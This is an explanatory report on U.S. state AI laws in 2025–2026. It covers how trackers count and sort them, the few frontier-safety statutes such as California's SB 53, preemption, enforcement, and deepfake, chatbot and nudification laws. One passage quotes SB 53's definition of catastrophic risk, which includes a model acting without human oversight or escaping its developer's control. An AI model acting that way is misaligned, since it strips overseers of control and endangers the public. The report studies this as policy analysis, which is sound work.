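# What State AI Laws Regulate and How Much of Them Concerns Catastrophic Risk

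## State AI law and catastrophic risk: the background

U.S. states pass more than a hundred laws on artificial intelligence (AI) a year, but only a few concern catastrophic risk, the danger that a highly capable AI model contributes to mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 159 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and 109 more by July 1, 2026. On that date, only California and New York had statutes requiring developers of the most advanced models to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The Illinois legislature had passed a similar bill, and Connecticut had adopted one part of this approach, protection for employees who report risks. Most of the other laws deal with more everyday issues, such as sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or video made with AI), companion chatbots and insurers'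 algorithms.

States may be neglecting catastrophic risk while they work on smaller problems, but the number of laws on each subject is not enough to establish this. A count gives a study commission the same weight as a statute that binds the world's leading AI companies. It also does not show whether work on deepfakes and chatbots leaves a state better prepared for more dangerous systems or diverts attention from them.

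### Why states legislate

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that no federal law gave any agency broad authority over how companies develop or use AI. The most expansive federal act, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, set up an office and committees to coordinate federal programs and supported a network of research institutes, but it did not regulate private companies. This was still the situation in April 2026, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026). In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the most Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak measure on the electricity costs of AI. Members of the newly elected Congress want to regulate AI. Londono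 (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill they pass will have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

States can legislate without waiting for Congress because they hold a general power to govern that the federal government lacks. The Supreme Court calls this the "police power", and it covers regulation for public health, safety and welfare (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, *Federal Preemption*, 2023). States use it to write criminal codes, protect consumers, regulate employment and set rules for their own agencies. Much of what trackers list as AI law extends these existing areas of law to AI. For example, a statute on how a health insurer may use an algorithm is insurance law, and a ban on fake nude images belongs with existing law on sexual offenses and harassment.

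Catastrophic risk fits this tradition less well. It is a matter of public safety, and so within the police power, but a company that trains a model in California sells it in every state, and the victims of a disaster could live anywhere. Center Forward says that most AI crosses state lines and would ordinarily fall to the federal government. States have acted largely because the federal government has not. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), described Republicans and Democrats in Illinois as cooperating to fill a vacuum left by Washington.

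### From bill to enacted law

State bills follow much the same path everywhere, and Colorado's 2024 act on AI and discrimination illustrates the steps. According to the legislature's record, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a sponsor introduced the bill in the Senate on April 10, 2024. The Judiciary Committee amended it, and the full Senate passed it on May 3. The House amended it further and passed it on May 8, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day. Governor Jared Polis signed it into law on May 17.

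The duties that Colorado's 2024 AI act placed on companies were to begin on February 1, 2026. Such delays are common because businesses and agencies need time to prepare. Colorado later postponed the start to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and in May 2026, before the duties began, Polis signed a narrower replacement. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A tally of laws enacted in 2024 still includes the original act.

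Most bills never become law. Some die when a session ends, though many states let unfinished bills carry over into the second year of a two-year session. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* notes that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which is one reason to be careful when comparing yearly totals. Governors veto other bills after both chambers pass them. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an early attempt to regulate the most powerful AI models.

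### Whom the laws bind, and against what

Most AI statutes that regulate business separate the company that builds a system from the company that uses it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines a developer as a person doing business in the state who develops or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer as a person doing business there who uses a high-risk system. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the developer and the employer that screens applicants with it is the deployer. One company can be both. In California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, to "deploy" a model instead means to make it available to others, so the party that deploys is normally the developer. This report uses "deployer" only for the company that uses a system.

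A private-sector mandate is a duty that a law places on private developers or deployers. For example, California and New York require operators of companion chatbots to warn users that they are not talking to a human. Many AI laws contain no such mandate. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, cites a Mississippi law on an AI study task force in its *2025 State of State AI Policy* as a statute with no mandate at all. A California law requires police to disclose when they used AI to write a report, but this duty falls on a public body.

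Narrow-harm laws address one kind of harm or one use of AI. The statutes that Iowa and Washington passed in 2026 to restrict health insurers' use of AI are typical. "Narrow" refers only to a law's scope, and the harm can still be severe, as when a patient dies because an insurer wrongly denied treatment.

A frontier model, by contrast, is defined by its own characteristics rather than by its use. SB 53, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models that are trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks, if their training used more computing power than a set threshold. The largest recent models behind assistants such as ChatGPT are clear examples. A program that only reads X-rays falls outside the definition, no matter how serious its mistakes are.

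The same statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to many deaths or serious injuries, or to enormous property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a biological or other weapon of mass destruction; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. One example would be a model helping someone release a pathogen in a city. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a flawed lending algorithm that treated a million applicants unfairly, one at a time, would not count as catastrophic in this sense, even if the total harm were very large.

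A frontier safety law places duties on frontier model developers in order to reduce catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 was the first in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed with its RAISE Act in December 2025.

### Punishing a use and managing a danger

The difference between the two kinds of law is clearest in practice. Suppose a man takes a colleague's photograph from social media, uses an AI tool to turn it into a sexual image and sends it to others. Under a typical deepfake statute, the offense is complete once he has made or shared the image. The authorities have to establish who made or sent it and that the victim did not consent, and the image itself is evidence. They do not need to know how the tool works, and the company that built it may never be involved in the case.

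SB 53, California's frontier safety law, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, to follow that framework, and to summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model. A developer that fails to publish breaks the law even if its model never hurts anyone. On paper, at least, a disaster would not by itself be a violation, because the penalties are for missing documents and reports, false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

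States have a reason to act on catastrophic risk before harm occurs. The threat of punishment deters some people from making deepfakes, and when it fails, the state can still punish the offender and help the victim. After an attack with a biological weapon, a fine would come too late, and the damage could exceed what any company can pay. But acting early means acting on incomplete information, and the company holds most of it. The state has to judge, without seeing the outcome, whether an assessment was serious and whether a safeguard is likely to work.

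The line between the two groups is somewhat blurred. SB 53 also applies after something goes wrong, because it requires developers to report critical incidents. And some narrow-harm laws are preventive. The chatbot warnings apply before any user is harmed, and Brennen describes a California bill, still pending in July 2026, that would require operators of companion chatbots to assess risks before release. If such rules spread, officials could gain practice reading risk assessments on a subject unrelated to catastrophe.

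### Who enforces a law

States have four main ways to enforce these statutes. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue for civil penalties. Colorado's 2024 act gave its attorney general sole power to enforce it and treated violations as deceptive trade practices under existing consumer law. SB 53 likewise lets only the attorney general seek its civil penalties.

An agency can also supervise companies directly, by writing rules or collecting reports. Insurance regulators have long done this, and Colorado's act deferred to their rules on insurers' algorithms. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, receives and reviews incident reports from developers, but it cannot itself sue for the law's penalties.

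The third route is the private lawsuit, which an injured person can bring without the state acting. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that Oregon's chatbot law allows such suits. SB 53 also allows a narrow set of them, by safety employees whose employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Finally, a prosecutor can bring charges where a law creates a crime, as many deepfake statutes do.

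The choice of who enforces a law affects which offices gain expertise, as well as the odds of a penalty. Police and district attorneys learn to trace images by working on prosecutions. An agency can learn how AI companies manage risk from developers' regular reports, if it has staff who understand the reports. Private suits may compensate victims well but leave the state's own offices knowing little more than before.

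### When a higher level of government prevails

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, or when state law displaces local law. Federal preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find that Congress preempted state law by implication, either because federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for the states, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety, or because state and federal law conflict. A conflict exists when a company cannot obey both sets of rules, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

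Without a broad federal AI statute, courts have little from which to infer preemption of this kind. This helps explain why the Trump administration, which opposes many state AI laws, has urged Congress to preempt them by statute. The administration's draft framework would spare state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to the National Law Review. Frontier safety laws are more exposed to preemption. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' historic police powers, but Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. States also have a much shorter history of regulating how companies build frontier models than of passing laws similar to deepfake bans, so they have less precedent to cite in defending frontier safety laws.

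SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides any city or county rule from 2025 onward that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Testing the finding

The first step in measuring how small a part catastrophic risk plays in state AI law is to count the laws. Research groups, consultancies and law firms keep databases and tallies, called trackers, but they define an AI law differently, so their totals differ. The next step is to sort the laws in the chosen count by target, meaning the conduct, use or system that each law mainly regulates.

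The titles of state AI laws are a poor guide to what they regulate, so understanding the main groups of laws requires reading their provisions. MultiState found that the final version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act applied many of the original private-sector mandates only to public bodies, although its title suggests a comprehensive code for the industry. The frontier-risk share is the number of frontier safety laws divided by the number of all AI laws in the stated count. The result depends on the denominator, and a share of all AI laws measures something different from a share of private-sector mandates.

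It is harder to establish how narrow-harm laws affect a state's oversight capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, legal powers, information and outside auditors it needs to check what AI developers do. These laws could build that capacity if the people and powers they bring in are also useful against larger dangers. They could also lead states to pass fewer or weaker frontier safety laws than they otherwise would have. Both effects may occur at once, and a low share of laws addressing catastrophic risk is compatible with either.

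## Counting the laws and sorting them by target

Published counts of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 range from 73 to 159. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, counted 73 in 27 states by late October. MultiState counted 144 for the full year, and New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159. Different cutoff dates explain little of this gap, because MultiState added only eight laws between November 21 and the end of the year. Most of the rest probably comes from disagreement about which subjects count as AI law and what counts as one law.

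### The main trackers

MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts 136 enacted laws out of 1,136 bills introduced by November 21, 2025, or 12%. For 2024, MultiState counted 99 laws from 635 bills. MultiState tracks bills for hundreds of clients, and its AI total covers everything those clients consider AI policy, including task forces, budget items, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and rules for generative AI.

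The New York University center studies technology policy as a whole. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, sorts 345 technology laws into eight categories and places 159 of them under AI. Data centers are a separate category, with 37 laws in 2025. Brennen kept the same division in the July 2026 count.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy nonprofit, counts far fewer laws because it focuses on what private companies must do. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) started from 210 bills introduced in 2025 that could affect companies directly or indirectly. It left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal statutes, and subjects such as elections, housing and public education. Excluding criminal statutes alone removes many of the deepfake laws that raise other totals. The forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists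 27 state laws enacted in 14 states from 2023 to 2025.

The law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) is a running list rather than an annual tally. In April 2026 it had more than 200 state laws, and users can filter them by state, effective date or subject.

Counts of state AI bills often come from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Gluck and colleagues count 1,033 bills on its 2025 list, about 30% of which would have placed obligations on industry. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites NCSL for 589 private-sector bills in 2025, but Gluck and colleagues put only 10.5% of the list, or about 108 bills, under private-sector use. The figures presumably differ because many bills carry several subject labels and Gluck and colleagues keep one for each.

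*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) combined NCSL's data with MultiState's, removed laws on automated vehicles, and counted 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, contained rules specifically for developers or deployers.

| Tracker | Period | Count | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2025 | 144 laws | Very broad, including budgets, task forces and autonomous vehicles |
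| Brennen and colleagues | 2025 | 159 laws | All AI subjects, with 37 data center laws counted apart |
| Brennen | 2026, to July 1 | 109 laws | The same, with 28 data center laws counted apart |
| Hayden | 2023–2025 | 276 laws | Broad, but without automated vehicles |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2023–2025 | 27 laws | Laws that affect private developers and deployers |
| Orrick | Running list, April 2026 | More than 200 laws | Laws of all years, sorted by subject |
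| NCSL, as broken down by Gluck and colleagues | 2025 | 1,033 bills | Bills introduced, most of which failed |

Other trackers cover only some subjects or states. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm, follows general consumer-transparency laws, health care and employment. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers selected topics in five states. A subject can seem dominant in such a tracker because other subjects are left out. Epstein Becker Green names health care as the most active area of 2026, while Brennen, who covers all subjects, names companion chatbots.

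### Why the totals differ

The total depends partly on whether budget laws count as AI laws. Hayden counted 43 budget laws among the 276, and the only AI provision in some of them is funding for a wildfire-forecasting project or a training program. A tracker that counted only laws that regulate AI would exclude most of the budget laws, lowering the total by up to 16%.

MultiState uses a broad definition that includes autonomous vehicles and facial recognition, but it counted 15 fewer laws in 2025 than the New York University center. The published descriptions of the two methods do not explain the difference.

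Trackers also differ in which laws they count as binding on companies. Gluck and colleagues listed 11 laws affecting industry that governors had signed by October 2025. Only seven of these appear among the 26 laws that MultiState classed as private-sector mandates a month later. MultiState's list lacks, for instance, a Connecticut privacy law with rules on automated decisions and a Montana law that requires risk management where AI controls critical infrastructure. It includes Maryland and Nebraska laws on health insurers' use of AI, which Gluck and colleagues did not list.

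Counts also depend on how companion bills are treated. In New York and several other states, legislators often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, and each pair can produce only one law. MultiState merges New York's pairs when it counts enacted laws but not when it counts bills introduced, which makes the success rate of bills look slightly lower than it is.

Amendments create a similar problem when someone adds up counts from several years. Colorado's 2024 AI act, its postponement and its replacement could each be counted as a new law in a different year, although the state has never had more than one such set of rules. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026, and Steptoe lists the original and the amendment as separate enacted items, so adding up its entries gives two frontier safety laws in New York instead of one. Gluck and colleagues leave out laws that only postpone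 an earlier one, while MultiState's 2025 list includes a Utah law that mainly keeps an existing act in force for longer.

A count of "enacted" laws can include bills that never became law. In most of their tables, Gluck and colleagues call a bill enacted once it has passed both chambers, whether or not the governor has signed it. Their 2025 list has 20 entries, nine of which were still awaiting a governor's decision in October. California's governor later vetoed at least two of those nine, according to Steptoe's tracker, one on children's use of companion chatbots and one on digital replicas of people.

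A smaller discrepancy comes from the legislative calendar. MultiState's 2025 total includes two Virginia laws that the governor signed in 2024, because they belonged to a session that ran into 2025.

For 2026, the most recent total is Brennen's count to July 1. The New York University center publishes its annual summary in December. On December 1, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) announced a technology trade association's review of the year, but the announcement describes themes and gives no total. States enacted 38 AI laws in the second half of 2025, by the New York University count. If they enacted as many in the second half of 2026, the year's total would be about 147, somewhat below the total for 2025. This is only an extrapolation, and it depends heavily on California, which had not enacted any AI laws by July 1.

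### What MultiState found for 2025

MultiState has published the most useful breakdown of a full set of enacted laws. It divided the 136 laws in the November 2025 count into four groups and updated the figures at the end of the year.

| Group | By November 21, 2025 | Full year |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 65 (48%) | 67 |
| Duties only on public-sector use of AI | 19 (14%) | 22 |
| No mandate | 26 (19%) | 27 |
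| Mandates on private developers or deployers | 26 (19%) | 28 |
| Total | 136 | 144 |

MultiState counted 110 of the 136 laws as placing no mandate on private developers or deployers. It sorted the other 26 by whether their mandates were broad or limited to an industry or use. Four laws, including California's SB 53, placed broad mandates on developers, and six placed narrow ones on them, covering chatbots or AI that poses as a health professional. One law applied broadly to deployers. The other 15 covered deployers in particular settings: five in health care, three on chatbots, two on sexual deepfakes, two on algorithmic pricing, and one each on schools, public utilities and food delivery.

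Some laws fit in two of the four groups, because "deepfakes" describes what a law targets, while the other three groups describe who has a duty, or whether anyone does. Texas SB 441, which MultiState discusses with the deepfake laws, also places a duty on private companies, since it requires apps and websites to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request. California AB 621 and Texas HB 581 also concern sexual deepfakes, but MultiState put them among the mandates on deployers. Sorting strictly by target would bring the deepfake total for November to at least 67, and sorting strictly by who bears the duty would raise the number of private-sector mandates above 26.

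MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) gave a higher deepfake figure, 68, earlier in the year. A running total of enacted laws should not fall, so MultiState presumably reclassified a few laws before November.

A more serious drawback of the mixture, for anyone interested in work, is that employment has no category of its own. A law requiring employers to tell applicants about an AI screening tool would count as a private-sector mandate, while a study of automation and jobs would count as having no mandate. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) describes a New York law that requires agencies to disclose their AI tools and prevents those tools from displacing workers or overriding union contracts. The law protects employees, but it would fall in MultiState's public-sector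 group because its duties are on public bodies. Gluck and colleagues do have an employment category, which makes up 9.6% of the labels they assigned to bills in 2025.

### A procedure for sorting

To keep these questions separate, a count needs several pieces of information about each law. The following procedure can start from the list in any of the broader trackers.

1. Set the period and keep only bills that became law within it, by the governor's signature or another route the state allows. Drop vetoed and pending bills.
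2. Merge companion bills into one entry. Link each amendment to the law it changes, so that it is possible to count both the laws passed in a year and the distinct sets of rules on the books.
3. Record one primary target, judged by the provisions that do most of the work in the final text.
4. Record who bears the main duty: a private developer, a private deployer, an individual user, a public body or nobody.
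5. Record the kind of duty, such as a criminal ban, a disclosure, a risk assessment or a study.
6. Give an omnibus law, meaning one that combines several subjects, a second label for its next most important target. Calculate shares from the primary labels alone, and use the second labels to check how far the result depends on the choice.

Counting only enacted laws changes the mix of subjects as well as the total. In MultiState's data, deepfakes accounted for 301 of the 1,080 bills introduced by the time of its earlier update, or 28%, but for 48% of the laws enacted by November. Deepfake bills evidently pass more easily than most, so a count of introduced bills would understate their share of enacted laws and overstate the share of subjects whose bills mostly fail.

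The choice of labels can distort the counts just as much. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) put 223 of that year's bills under its largest theme, the public sector's own use of AI, but only 64 under biometrics and deepfakes and 72 under child safety. Even if every child-safety bill concerned deepfakes, those last two themes together would contain fewer than half as many bills as MultiState's deepfake group.

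Some laws have two subjects and need a second label, but second labels make double counting easy. Orrick's April 2026 update lists one Utah bill, HB 276, under government, online platforms and transparency. This helps a lawyer looking for rules on one subject, but someone counting the entries would count the bill three times. Gluck and colleagues' chart of 210 bills also gives some bills more than one label. Its finance category makes up 0.4% of the chart, which is less than one bill in 210, so the percentages must be shares of the total number of labels, which is larger than the number of bills.

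### Five hard cases

Careful people following the procedure could disagree about how to code the laws below. The table gives the most defensible coding for each.

| Law | Primary target | Who bears the duty | Kind of duty | Second label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Government use of AI | Public bodies, with some duties on private parties | Bans and disclosures | Harmful uses of AI in general |
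| California AB 853 (2025) | Labeling of AI-generated content | Private hosting platforms | Condition on hosting AI systems | None |
| Connecticut's omnibus law (2026) | Employment | Employers and frontier developers | Disclosure and protection from retaliation | Frontier models |
| Mississippi SB 2426 (2025) | General AI policy | Public body | Study | None |
| Oklahoma's data center act (2026) | Outside the count | Electric companies | Pricing rules | None |

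Texas HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, has received three different labels. MultiState treated it as a law on state use of AI in its earlier update and as a broad mandate on developers in November. Gluck and colleagues classified it under regulatory sandboxes, programs that let companies test AI under supervision. Each label describes part of the act. It bans several harmful uses, such as encouraging self-harm, and requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Government use is the better primary target because many of the act's duties bind only public bodies. If each law could have only one label, moving HB 149 would raise MultiState's public-sector group from 19 to 20 and cut the private-sector mandates from 26 to 25. With target and duty recorded separately, the government-use total still rises by one, but the act also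 remains in the count of laws that bind private parties.

California AB 853 amends the state's earlier AI Transparency Act. From 2027, platforms that host generative AI systems may not knowingly offer ones that fail to embed the disclosures California requires in AI-generated content. MultiState calls this a broad mandate on developers, although a hosting platform need not have built any of the systems it offers. Labeling is a more accurate target for the law than deepfakes, because it applies to harmless images as much as to harmful ones. A coder who filed it under deepfakes because embedded disclosures help people recognize fakes would raise that group from 65 to 66. AB 853 counts as one of the laws enacted in 2025 but, because it is an amendment, not as a distinct set of rules.

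Connecticut's 2026 omnibus law matters more for the catastrophic-risk count. It combines rules on AI in the workplace, including disclosure when AI plays a part in layoffs, with protection for employees of frontier developers who report dangers. Its primary label is employment, but it also counts as a frontier law if any relevant provision is enough, which is a large change in a group with only a few members. A tracker that listed each part by subject could show the same act three times. Giving the act a second label records its frontier provision without adding to the total number of laws, and readers can then calculate the frontier-risk share with and without Connecticut.

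Task-force laws are easy to code, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give them. Mississippi SB 2426, for example, belongs in a count of all enacted AI laws because it is an enacted law about AI, but it does not belong in a count of private-sector mandates. MultiState's 26 laws without a mandate also include other kinds of measures, such as permission to test autonomous vehicles. Removing all 26 would reduce the November total from 136 to 110 and raise every other group's share by almost a quarter, without any change in what states require. If a task force studies a particular subject, such as AI in schools, the law should be coded with that subject as its target.

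Oklahoma's Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act requires electric companies to charge very large customers for the costs they create. AI is the main reason such laws have become urgent, but the act regulates electricity prices and has no rules for AI systems. The procedure therefore excludes it, as the New York University center does. By contrast, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025 Enacted Legislation* lists a California law on data centers and electric companies under "Developers", next to SB 53. Whether to count data center laws affects the totals more than any of the other four choices. Including them would raise the New York University figure from 159 to 196 for 2025, and from 109 to 137 for the first half of 2026.

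### How the mix changed from 2025 to 2026

Brennen's count offers the best comparison between 2025 and 2026 because the same group used the same categories and the same cutoff date in both years. States enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by July 1, compared with 121 by that date in 2025. The number of states with at least one new AI law fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some legislatures. Another likely cause is that Texas, Montana and Nevada had no regular session in 2026. Legislators remained interested in AI, since Engine reports more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in 2026, compared with MultiState's 1,208 for all of 2025.

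The clearest change is in laws on companion chatbots. Brennen counts two in 2025, in California and New York, and 14 in the first half of 2026, about one in eight of the new AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum uses a wider definition and counts five states with chatbot laws in 2025, adding Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, which makes the increase look smaller but still large. Republicans controlled the governorship and both chambers in eight of the 14 states with new laws in 2026, and Democrats did in the other six. About 31% of the laws enacted in 2026 had sponsors from both parties, almost the same share as in 2025.

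States also added consumer protections. Brennen found at least six new laws on health insurers' use of AI by July, while MultiState's list of private-sector mandates for all of 2025 has three on insurers' coverage decisions, in Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. The two trackers may have searched differently, so the comparison is rough. Several states, including Connecticut, Nebraska and Maryland, also restricted the use of AI to adjust prices.

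All of the dozens of comprehensive bills against discrimination by algorithms failed in 2025, according to Brennen and colleagues, and in 2026 Colorado scaled back the only major law that had passed. The number of data center laws barely changed, with 27 by July 2025 and 28 by July 2026. Most of the earlier laws offered tax incentives, while many of the new ones protect electricity customers or give states more control over construction.

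Frontier safety remained a small category. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found bills on catastrophic risk in six states early in 2026. By July, Brennen expected only Illinois to enact one. Steptoe listed the Illinois act, SB 315, as enacted by August 3, so the total of 109 does not include it.

It is unknown whether deepfake laws still make up almost half of the total, because MultiState's figures cover 2025 and Brennen mentions continued interest in sexual images made without consent but gives no number for 2026. The growth of chatbot laws alone does not show that deepfake laws are no longer the largest category.

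Brennen suggests that federal policy influenced the new mix. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened many state AI laws but said federal preemption should not cover child safety and data centers, among other areas, and states were active in both. The evidence for this influence is weak, as Brennen partly concedes, because both subjects would have attracted attention anyway. The order also came too late to have caused the turn toward narrower laws, since Brennen and colleagues had already described 2025 as a "year of narrowing priorities" in a report they wrote before Trump signed it.

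Chatbot laws will probably make up a larger share of the full-year total than of the July figures. Brennen's count came too early to include California, and Jones reports that the state later enacted several laws on chatbots and digital replicas.

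## Laws on deepfakes, chatbots and consumer services

Deepfake laws made up almost half of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025, and companion chatbots drew the most legislative activity in 2026. Most deepfake laws punish the people who make or share the images, but some newer ones also apply to the companies that host the images or build the tools. The most ambitious of these, a Minnesota ban on software that undresses people in photographs, took effect in August 2026, and a federal appeals court put it on hold two months later. Chatbot laws have mostly applied to companies from the start, though they regulate how a service treats its users more than how developers build the underlying model.

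### Four kinds of deepfake law

State deepfake laws mainly cover sexual images of adults, sexual images of children, election material, and the use of a person's voice or likeness. The laws in each category extend an older body of law, so the wrong that a prosecutor or victim has to prove depends on the category. The table gives an example of each.

| Subject and example | Who is liable | What the prosecutor or victim must prove | Remedy |
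|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of adults (Texas SB 441, 2025) | Anyone who makes the image or distributes it electronically | A knowing act, a realistic image and no valid consent | Misdemeanor conviction and restitution, with damages available in a civil suit |
| Sexual images of children (Texas SB 441, 2025) | Anyone who makes the image or distributes it electronically | All of the above, and that the person depicted is under 18 | Felony conviction and restitution, with damages available in a civil suit |
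| Election material (Minnesota, 2023) | Anyone who spreads a fake and knows, or should know, that it is one | A realistic fake, no consent, a date close to an election, and intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Criminal penalties, and loss of the nomination or office for a state or local candidate |
| Voice and likeness (Tennessee's ELVIS Act, 2024) | People who use a voice or face without permission, and companies that offer tools made for copying them | No permission, and that the defendant knew this | Damages and court orders to stop |

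Texas has made sexual deepfakes fairly easy to prosecute. Its earlier offense covered only videos made with intent to deceive. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 441* removed both limits, so still pictures now count, and labeling a picture as fake is no defense. Consent is valid only if the person depicted signed a plain-language agreement that describes the material. Making the image is a crime even if nobody else sees it, and threatening to make one in order to harass or extort someone is a separate offense.

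A victim who sues the maker for damages has to prove more than the prosecutor does. The victim must show that the defendant intended harm, that the image caused it, and that the material revealed who the victim was. The act lets victims sue under a pseudonym and gives them ten years to sue from when they discover the image or turn 18, whichever is later.

For images of children, the Texas act mainly raises the penalty. Older laws on child sexual abuse material cover more, because they also punish possession and apply even if the child consented. How far the Constitution lets them cover AI images depends partly on whether the images show a real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appear to show minors, because the ban covered material that was neither obscene nor made by abusing a child. The Court did not consider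 a related provision on altered pictures of identifiable children. A state law is therefore more likely to survive a constitutional challenge when it punishes a fake nude of an actual pupil than when it punishes a picture of an invented child, unless that picture is legally obscene.

Election deepfake laws apply only to fakes with a political element. The text of Minnesota's law appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The law originally covered the 90 days before an election, and a 2024 amendment added the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the whole period of absentee voting. It requires intent to influence the election result, but this excludes very little because almost everyone who shares political material hopes to do that. In practice, the main limit on the law's scope is its definition of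 a deepfake, which requires a depiction so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it.

Likeness laws grew out of the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their names and faces. Tennessee's ELVIS Act extended this protection to voices. It also lets people sue a company that distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to reproduce someone's voice or likeness without permission. Under this provision, a singer could sue the operator of a website built to clone famous voices, but probably not the developer of a general-purpose model that can imitate singers, because imitating them is not the model's main purpose.

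### Duties on hosts and tools

Prosecuting users has limits, because the person who made an image may be anonymous or live abroad, and a conviction does not remove the copies. A website can take an image down within hours, and the company that runs an image generator can stop the software from producing it. States have begun to place duties on both websites and image-generator companies.

Texas's SB 441 requires a website or app to remove a sexual deepfake within 72 hours of a request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies that it knows of. It must also offer an easy way to file a request. A host that fails to remove an image is liable to the victim for damages, and the attorney general can seek a court order against repeat violators. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act now sets a shorter deadline of 48 hours for the platforms it covers. Its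 removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*.

Texas goes beyond removal by making the owner of a "nudification application" liable to the victim if the owner knew of or recklessly disregarded the lack of consent. The same standard applies to companies that recklessly process payments for such images. A nudification application is an AI program designed and marketed mainly for making fake intimate images, so the definition excludes general-purpose image generators, which are neither designed nor marketed mainly for this use.

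The criminal part of SB 441 could still apply to the developer of a general-purpose generator, but the act gives that developer a defense. The developer has to show that its terms of use forbade the images, that users had to acknowledge those terms, and that it took technical steps to prevent the images. The act's examples of such steps include training the software to recognize prohibited material, filtering outputs before a user sees them, and removing prohibited material from the training data. This deepfake law can therefore affect how a company builds its model, but only by rewarding precautions, and it sets no standard for how well the filters must work.

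Two other 2025 laws target tools and the businesses behind them. Texas HB 581 requires websites that offer tools for making artificial sexual material to check users' ages, and it allows the tools to use a person's face and body only if that person is an adult who has consented. According to MultiState's summary, California AB 621 makes services liable if they knowingly or recklessly help deepfake pornography sites keep running.

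Minnesota took a much stricter approach in May 2026. The legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or doing it for them. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it realistically shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The act also bans advertising such services. It exempts software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, which protects ordinary photo-editing programs in which a person does the work by hand.

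The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money goes to services for crime victims. The act's text has no exception for people who agree, although news reports often describe it as a ban on images made without consent. It also does not mention the company's knowledge or intent, or offer a defense like the one in Texas for a developer that took precautions.

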